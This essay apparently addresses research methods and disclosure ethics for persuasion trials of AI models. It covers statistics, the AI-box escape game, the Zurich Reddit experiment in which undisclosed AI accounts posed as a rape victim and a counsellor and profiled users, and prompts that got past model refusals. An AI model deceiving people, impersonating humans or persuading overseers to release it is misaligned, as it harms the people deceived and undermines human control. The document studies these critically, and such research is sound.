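With no successes in 20 attempts, the default number of conversations in MakeMePay, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 14%. That may be too high to reassure a bank with thousands of employees. To get the limit below 1%, a team would need 299 attempts without a success. If one attempt succeeded, the team would need about 473 attempts in total.

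The attempts also have to be separate tests of the defence. Twenty messages to one careful employee are mostly evidence about that employee. Dropping attempts raises the upper limit on the success rate. If five of the 20 attempts crashed before the target saw anything, the team has no successes in 15 attempts, and the limit is 18%.

Researchers can make a similar mistake when two persuaders score the same. In the 2024 spear-phishing study, the AI's email and the experts' both had a 54% click rate. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 28 points in the experts' favour to 27 points in the AI's, so one could have been much better than the other.

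Suppose the true rates were 54% and 44%. With 25 people in each group, the study would have had about an 11% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would have needed about 390 people per group to raise that chance to 80%.

A team that wants to show that two persuaders are about equal has to set the largest difference it will count as roughly equal. If that limit is 10 percentage points, the team can claim rough equality when the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, falls between −10 and 10. If both true rates are 54%, the team needs about 425 people per group for an 80% chance of being able to make that claim. With a limit of 5 points, it needs about 1,700.

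### Exclusions before persuasion and losses after it

If researchers exclude someone from a trial because of what they did before the persuader made contact, the persuader can't have caused the exclusion. It changes whom the result describes, but it shouldn't favour either persuader. But if someone leaves after the conversation starts, the persuader may have driven them away, so the people who remain in each group may no longer be comparable.

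*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a trial can lose in both ways. It tested whether a persuader, either a person or OpenAI's 2025 model o3, could get a target to choose a particular policy out of three by deciding which facts to reveal. In the second experiment, the targets were people following values the researchers had assigned them, such as liking fast technical progress and disliking public trust in AI. Before hearing from the persuader, each target picked the policy that seemed best under those values.

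The researchers started 413 trials. In 47 cases the game didn't finish, for example because someone disconnected. They excluded another 182 because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values, which left 184 trials, or 45% of those started. In the remaining trials, o3 succeeded 58% of the time and the human persuaders 35%. The researchers had planned for 200 trials per condition but reduced that to 100 when the dropouts made it too expensive. Each condition ended up with between 35 and 62 trials.

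Of the 182 exclusions, only those from a target's first game were certain to come before any persuasion. Targets made their first choice in each game before the persuader wrote anything, but they could play up to five games, always with the same kind of persuader. By the second game, a target had already talked to o3 or to a person, which may have affected how carefully they made their first choice in later games.

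In the third experiment, where targets followed their own values, the two groups had very different exclusion rates:

| | Human persuader | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment (assigned values) | 93 of 199 (47%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Third experiment (targets' own values) | 99 of 204 (49%) | 125 of 166 (75%) |

The 370 finished games in the third experiment weren't independent. If they had been, chance would almost never have produced a gap of 27 points. But the experiment had only 79 participants, including the human persuaders, so a few unusual people could explain part of the gap. Earlier conversations with o3 could also explain some of it. Whatever the reason, the targets who remained in the two groups may have differed from the start.

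Moore and colleagues also analysed all the finished games, without excluding anyone for their first choice, and this changed some of the conclusions. In one version of the third experiment, persuaders couldn't see what the target knew or wanted. In this version, o3 had no significant lead over the human persuaders in the 80 games kept after exclusions (*p* = 0.58), but it had a significant lead across all 187 (*p* = 0.028 after correction for several tests). By contrast, o3's gain from seeing the target's knowledge and values was significant only with the exclusions.

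The smaller set fits the team's question better, because its targets initially preferred a policy that the persuader had to talk them out of, but the larger set stays closer to the groups that the researchers formed at random. The paper usefully reports both analyses, since the finding is fragile when they disagree.

The unfinished games are harder to deal with, because nobody knows what the target would have chosen. The paper's breakdown of exclusions covers only finished games, so readers can't tell whether targets left games with o3 more often than games with people. If they did, researchers can use Lee bounds, a method named after the economist David Lee, to work out how much the missing games might have distorted the comparison.

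In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 100 people to a human fundraiser and 100 to an AI. In the human group, 90 people finish the conversation and 36 of them donate, which is 40%. In the AI group, only 72 finish and 36 of them donate, which is 50%. The AI may lead by 10 points only because it drove away people who weren't going to donate.

The method assumes that everyone who would finish with the AI would also finish with the human. The human group's 90 finishers then include about 18 who would have quit if they had talked to the AI. A fair comparison would leave those 18 out, but the researchers can't tell who they are, so they try both extremes:

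1. If all 18 were donors, then 18 of the other 72 people donated, or 25%. The AI leads by 25 points.
2. If none of the 18 were donors, then 36 of the other 72 donated, or 50%. The AI has no lead.

Among people who would finish with either fundraiser, the true lead is therefore between 0 and 25 points, before allowing for chance. Dropouts could account for the entire 10-point lead.

The assumption can fail, because some people might quit only when they talk to a human, out of embarrassment, while others quit only when they talk to the AI. Without the assumption, the researchers can fill in every missing result first in the human's favor and then in the AI's. The AI's lead among all 200 people could then be anything from −10 to 28 points. It is much better to keep people in the trial, for example by asking everyone for a final decision even if they stop the conversation early.

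### When the testers fail

According to *How to Integrate Social Engineering into an Information Security Assessment*, a determined tester rarely fails to trick targets into releasing sensitive information. Like the AI-box record, this practitioner's impression is weak evidence because nobody has counted the attempts behind it. If it is right, though, failures are rare and worth explaining in detail.

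A report can start with how far each attempt got. Rhino Security Labs' *RSL Example Social Engineering Report V3* (2016) divides a test into gathering information, preparing scenarios and payloads, engaging the targets, and reporting, with optional staff training. An attempt that ended because the testers found no phone numbers gives some evidence about what the company publishes, but none about how staff would have handled the call.

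For each attempt that reached a target, the report should state what the tester tried, what stopped it, who reported it and how quickly. Here is an invented entry:

> In attempt 14, a tester phoned the help desk at 10:12, posing as an employee, and asked for a password reset. The clerk followed the rule to call back on the number in the staff directory, which the tester could not answer. The clerk told the security team at 10:31, and the team warned the other clerks at 10:50.

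From this, the company learns that the callback rule worked, and that for 38 minutes another clerk could have received the same call without being warned. If the clerk had refused because she recognised the tester's voice, the attempt would also have failed, but the company would have learned nothing about the rule. Scarfone and colleagues recommend looking for the root cause of each weakness after a test, and note that it may lie in an organisation's procedures rather than its technology. It makes sense to look for the cause of each successful defence too.

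Reporting times are easy to misread because most people never report anything. Suppose that in the invented invoice test, 30 of the 200 employees reported the email, half of them within 12 minutes. "The typical employee reported it in 12 minutes" would be false, since 170 employees never reported it. The firm should say that 15% reported it and give the time of the first report next to the time of the first stolen password. If the first password was stolen after 4 minutes and the first report came after 6, the report was too late to prevent that theft, but it could still have protected others if the security team acted on it.

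A failed attempt is evidence about a defence only if the attempt was competent. Suppose a manager thinks the staff are equally likely to be well or badly prepared. A competent attempt would succeed 5% of the time against well-prepared staff and 60% of the time against badly prepared staff. If it fails, the probability that the staff are well prepared rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. A clumsy attempt might succeed 1% of the time against well-prepared staff and 2% of the time against badly prepared staff. If that one fails, the probability barely changes from 50%, because the attempt would almost certainly have failed in either case.

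A success needs no such check. If even a clumsy message gets a password, the defence is weak.

The AI-box record has this problem too. One gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage was impressed by his play, but described the other games they knew about as insincere, with AI players who played badly or hardly tried. If that is true of most games, the gatekeepers' many wins are weak evidence that a person can hold out against a skilled persuader. A trial in which an AI model refused to try is weak evidence for the same reason.

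Testers can check competence in several ways. They can send each message to their own mailbox to confirm that it arrives and the link works. They can try the same approach on consenting, untrained volunteers, and if it fails with them too, its failure with trained staff means little. An experienced tester who doesn't know the results can also rate a sample of the messages.

These checks need to happen before anyone sees the outcome. Otherwise the testers could call every failed attempt incompetent, and no defence could pass. The checks can also change the result. If a firm makes 20 attempts without success, the upper limit on the success rate is 14%. If it then finds that 12 of the emails never left its server, it has tested its staff only eight times, and the limit rises to 31%.

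### A specimen results table

The numbers below are invented results for the bank trial described in the specimen rules. In that trial, an AI agent tried to get a dummy password and the £20 bonus that went with it from each of 200 volunteers.

| Result | Number | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the register | 200 | One for each volunteer |
| Ended before the agent sent anything | 12 | Leave out but report: 8 server faults and 4 early withdrawals |
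| Agent sent at least one message | 188 | The denominator |
| Employee entered the password | 13 | Success: 6.9% of 188 (95% interval 4–11%) |
| Email filter stopped every message | 22 | Failure, because the filter is part of the defence |
| Employee didn't respond | 84 | Failure |
| Employee checked the story and refused | 19 | Failure |
| Employee reported the message | 36 | Failure: 21 reported it within an hour |
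| Attempt broke off after the first message | 14 | Unknown: 6 withdrawals, 5 stops because the agent went out of scope and 3 crashes |
| Possible successes, including the unknown cases | 13 to 27 | 6.9% to 14.4% of 188 |
| Sampled messages that a rater found competent | 46 of 50 | Rated before anyone saw the results |

The bank could have reported a 19% success rate from the same data by counting only the 68 employees who entered the password, refused after checking or reported the message. That figure describes people who engaged with the message and would be useful for deciding how to train them. The 6.9% figure better measures how often the agent got a password from a volunteer it tried to reach.

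The 14 attempts that broke off could double the success rate. The six employees who withdrew may have been the most suspicious or the most upset of the volunteers, so the bank should ask them why they left, if they are willing to say. The report must also list the five out-of-scope attempts on a separate line, as the rules of engagement require.

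## Deciding what to publish

A results table shows how many attempts succeeded, but not what the persuader wrote or why the target gave in. The conversations would show this, but publishing them could embarrass the targets or give a fraudster a tested script. A team doesn't have to release everything or nothing, because each part of the record allows a different check:

| Part | What an outsider can check | What its release could expose |
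|---|---|---|
| Outcome and counts | Whether the headline matches the results | Very little |
| Protocol | Whether the winning condition fits the claim and the team kept to its plan | Pretexts that the team wants to use again |
| Prompts | What the researchers told the AI to do | Instructions that someone could reuse |
| Model name, version and settings | Whether the result concerns a current model, and whether a rerun agrees | Little, unless the model is unreleased |
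| Data on each attempt | The arithmetic, and whether another analysis gives the same answer | The identity of targets in small groups |
| Transcripts | Whether the persuader lied, refused or broke the rules, and whether the team scored it correctly | Personal details, and material for training a better persuader |

OpenAI's system cards for o1 and GPT-4.5 report results from MakeMePay, but neither includes the full conversations. Outsiders can rerun the test only on released models, so they have to trust the company's account of the versions it tested before adding safeguards.

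### The AI-box secrecy rule

Players of the AI-box game disclose much less. Yudkowsky's protocol lets them reveal only the outcome, unless both consent to share more. He gives two reasons for this: the players needn't worry about embarrassment over the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy, and sceptics can't read how a gatekeeper lost and decide that they wouldn't have been convinced.

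The first reason justifies keeping the conversation off the internet. The protocol frees the AI player from the usual ethical limits on argument, and fewer people would agree to play if they expected strangers to read the result. But secrecy may affect who wins. A gatekeeper who will never have to explain a release has less reputation to protect than a real guard, who would expect to answer to an employer.

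The second reason is only partly right. Someone reading a transcript knows how the game ended and isn't the person the AI player was trying to persuade, so "that wouldn't have worked on me" is a poor prediction. But sometimes it would be true, because the gatekeeper might have given in to a weak argument, and secrecy hides those cases too. Secrecy also doesn't stop a sceptic from assuming that the gatekeeper was weak-willed. Inviting the sceptic to play would be a better answer.

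Critics of the rule point out that outsiders can't distinguish persuasion from collusion. The AI player might have bribed the gatekeeper, or the gatekeeper might have reported a release to make people take the risks of AI more seriously. Suppose a reader thinks that a human player has a 10% chance of really persuading a gatekeeper, and that one in 20 gatekeepers who weren't persuaded would falsely report a release. The probability that a reported release is genuine is then 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90), or 69%. For a sceptic who puts the chance of persuasion at 1%, it is only 17%, so the outcome alone is least convincing to the people the game was meant to convince.

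Defenders reply that several people have reported losing as gatekeeper, and a conspiracy among all of them is unlikely. If each of the six AI wins in the known record had an independent 20% chance of being staged, the chance that all six were staged would be about 1 in 16,000. This argument makes bribery a less plausible explanation, but it is weaker against a shared wish to support the cause, which could influence several gatekeepers at once. A transcript wouldn't prove that a win was genuine either, since two players could agree on a bribe by phone and then act out a conversation.

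Transcripts are more useful for judging whether the game resembled a real situation. A gatekeeper might have given in to end an unpleasant conversation that a real guard could have left. Critics can't rely on questioning the players instead, because they can't anticipate every flaw and may disagree with the players about what counts as one. Critics also argue that real guards would probably train on records of earlier attempts. If so, gatekeepers who can't read past games are less prepared than the guards they represent.

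Hal Finney proposed interviewing the gatekeeper in public before the game, with questioners also suggesting reasons to keep the AI confined. This would partly make up for the secrecy, because a gatekeeper who then lost couldn't easily claim to have been indifferent all along. It would also give the gatekeeper a public position to defend, which would probably make the AI player's task harder. The interview wouldn't expose a bribe or show what happened during the game. A second interview afterwards could at least show whether the gatekeeper's views on confining an AI had changed, without revealing the conversation.

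One useful safeguard in the protocol is that the loser reports the result. A gatekeeper who releases the AI sends a message saying so, digitally signed if possible. If the gatekeeper doesn't release it, the AI player announces the failure. This makes it hard for either player to invent a win alone, though a signature proves only who sent the message.

### Releasing data but not conversations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released their analysis code, exact prompts and enough data to reproduce every reported result, but only 24 example conversations out of 18,978. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, forbids sharing transcripts with third parties. The researchers give two reasons for this: the conversations often contain personal data, and transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could be used to train persuasive models.

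An outsider can still recalculate the AI's lead over the debaters, but the explanation for that lead is harder to check. The team used software to count the factual claims in the conversations, and the released data include measures computed from the transcripts. A reader can use those measures to confirm that conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but can't check whether the software counted the claims correctly. The 24 examples don't help much, because even a random sample of that size would have a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of missing a fault that affected 5% of conversations.

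Privacy is a strong reason to withhold the rest, since people who talk about politics for a quarter of an hour may well mention their health, work or family. Published conversations could also be used to train models to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected some of their conversations for this purpose, then tested the effect.

It is less clear how much withholding protects against misuse. Anyone can give the published prompts to a commercial model and get a similar persuader, so withholding makes it harder to train a better one but doesn't prevent copying. A researcher or a fraudster could also train a model on public Reddit arguments that users have marked as having changed their minds.

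### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025, a research team at the University of Zurich had to decide whether to publish results from people who had never agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team secretly ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta".

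The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described the design in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. A generic reply used only the post. A personalised one also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned a delta. For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, had a model pick the best in a knockout tournament and posted the winner after a random delay. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

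| Reply | Share that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% (13–25%) |
| Generic AI | 17% (12–23%) |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% (5–14%) |
| Human baseline | 3% (2–3%) |

The draft summarises this as three to six times the human rate. But the team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed only 478, because it discarded every post that was deleted after the AI commented. The AI's comment could have influenced the deletion. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 of the 478 comments earned a delta. Counting every deleted post as a failure would give 70 in 1,061, or 6.6%, which is about 2.4 times the human rate. The human rate might also change if the researchers treated its deleted posts the same way, but readers would need the data to check.

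The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told users the following month in a post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They objected that the accounts had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, profiled users and posed as people such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. They also wrote that the ethics committee had approved a different kind of argument, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. They had asked the university to apologise, review its approval process and do what it could to stop publication.

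The university's ethics commission replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that it would review such studies more strictly. It had no legal power to block publication, and thought blocking it would be "not proportionate to the importance of the insights the study yields". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the commission had earlier given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

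Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. SWI swissinfo.ch reported concerns that profiling users might have violated data protection law. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes their apology, in which they regretted the discomfort they might have caused and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

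The researchers published a prompt, quoted by 404 Media, in which they falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent". Nobody could have discovered this from the delta rates, which is why publishing prompts matters.

### Should the team have published?

One argument for publishing is that the experiment measured how people respond to persuasion on a forum they chose, when they don't know that researchers are watching. Most trials can't measure this because their paid volunteers know they are being studied. The draft also reports that no user said they suspected the accounts' comments were AI-generated. Platforms that want to detect such accounts need to know this, and suppressing the paper would withhold it without undoing the deception.

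The moderators replied that the study showed nothing new and that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without deceiving anyone. This goes too far, because in an offline test the original poster never sees the AI's reply and so can't be persuaded by it. But the team could instead have invited volunteers to a similar forum of its own. The moderators also told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, though they wrote in their post that they would have refused this experiment.

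Their argument about incentives is much better. If researchers can break the rules, accept a warning and still publish a famous paper, others may decide that the warning is worth it. Refusing to publish takes away the reward. This could deter academics, who usually need journal articles, though it wouldn't deter propagandists.

Publication can also deny participants a choice they should have had about the use of their data. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let users withdraw their data. Even research that only reads public posts can upset the people who wrote them. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team that retracted a paper after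 complaints that it had distressed the community it studied.

In this case, not publishing removed the researchers' reward, but the finding still circulated. The draft is still available because Retraction Watch saved a copy before public access ended. Journalists have repeated its claim that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, so the claim is well known even though nobody outside the team can check it.

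Researchers can still study some of the experiment, because Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI's comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 1,515 discussions, more than the draft covers, perhaps partly because the experiment was still running when the team wrote it. The archive doesn't identify which model wrote each comment or which of the three groups it belonged to, so nobody can use it to redo the Zurich team's analysis or test whether personalisation worked. For most of Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, by contrast, outsiders can redo the analysis but can't read what the AI said.

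It might have been better to release the findings without rewarding the original team. The university could have contacted the affected users, removed the data of anyone who objected, and let an independent group publish the remaining figures without crediting that team. This would still have used data from people who never replied to the notice, but it would at least have given them a choice and let readers learn how much the deleted posts mattered.

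### Why people can't be patched

Computer security has a standard way to handle dangerous findings, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, and they agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The maker writes a fix and users install it. The researcher then publishes the details so that others can check the fix and look for similar flaws. If the maker does nothing, the researcher can still publish at the deadline, which gives the maker a reason to act.

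This works because someone is responsible for the software and can repair it. Nobody can issue an update that makes people immune to flattery or false urgency. Warnings help only somewhat. In the Dutch ministry experiment, employees who had received three emails about phishing still gave up passwords nearly three-quarters as often as the control group. So if a paper on human susceptibility is delayed by 90 days, people may be just as susceptible when it comes out.

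Some persuasion trials find weaknesses that someone can fix. If a prompt gets past a model's refusals, the developer can improve the model's safeguards. If a bank's help desk resets passwords without calling back, the bank can enforce its callback rule. Reddit can improve its detection of AI accounts, and said after the Zurich experiment that it would. The team should notify whoever can act, set a deadline for the fix, and then publish.

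For everything else, the team has to decide whether the details would help defenders more than attackers. The general finding that an AI persuades partly by supplying a lot of information is useful to a regulator and hard for a fraudster to profit from. A set of messages ranked by how many pensioners they fooled would be much more useful to the fraudster. The team can publish the general finding and withhold the messages.

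### Letting some people see the transcripts

An independent reader can check private conversations without making them public. After Tuxedage beat SoundLogic in the AI-box game, a third person read the log. A reader in that role could answer a few questions fixed beforehand, such as whether the players followed the rules and whether anyone mentioned a real-world reward. This protects the players from embarrassment, but the reader can't see messages sent elsewhere and may be a friend of one of the players. Using two readers, one chosen by a critic, and reporting where they disagree would be more convincing.

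The method also suits large trials. Someone who reads 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no rule-breaking can be 95% confident that it occurred in less than about 1% of all the trial's conversations. At five minutes per conversation, reading the sample takes 25 hours, whereas reading all 18,978 conversations from the trials by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues would take almost 1,600 hours.

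Redaction takes longer because someone has to check every conversation before release. Moore and colleagues reviewed all their transcripts to remove identifying information, which was manageable with hundreds of games. But removing names may not hide the identity of someone who described an unusual job or illness. Cutting more makes the transcript less useful, especially in a trial of personalised persuasion, where readers need to see how the AI used those details. Redaction also does little about the training risk, because a model can still learn from a conversation that doesn't identify anyone.

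Controlled access deals with both risks better. Approved researchers could read the transcripts on a secure computer that blocks copying, and staff would check any results before releasing them. Alternatively, outsiders could send analysis code to the team and get back only totals. For example, they could test whether a different way of counting factual claims gives the same answer, which would fill the main gap in what Hackenburg and colleagues released. The institute's current policy appears to rule out the first arrangement but not necessarily the second.

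Whoever controls access can keep critics out, and a company that wants its model to look safe has a reason to reject the people most likely to find a problem. An independent panel should therefore decide on applications and publish how many it refuses and why. Participants also need to know before the trial that approved outsiders may read what they write.

Delayed release is useful when the danger is temporary. For example, a bank can withhold its pretexts until the trial ends so that the remaining volunteers don't recognise them. Delay is much less useful for personal data, which can still embarrass someone years later. It also makes a trial harder to repeat, because the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. The team should fix the release date in advance, since it is easy to keep postponing an awkward publication.

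In the invented bank trial, the researchers could publish the protocol, the counts and the model's name as soon as the trial ended. Before publishing, they would send the developer any prompt that had got past its safeguards. They would delete the volunteers' names after 90 days. Before then, if the volunteers had agreed at the start, the researchers would redact the emails and place them under controlled access.

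The researchers would need to take care with the data on each attempt. The bank had promised to look only at group totals, but a public row for "engineer, joined in 1994, entered the password" could identify someone to their manager. The researchers could leave out job details, or combine them into groups of at least ten people and check that no group had a 100% success rate, which would reveal to the manager that everyone in the group had been fooled.
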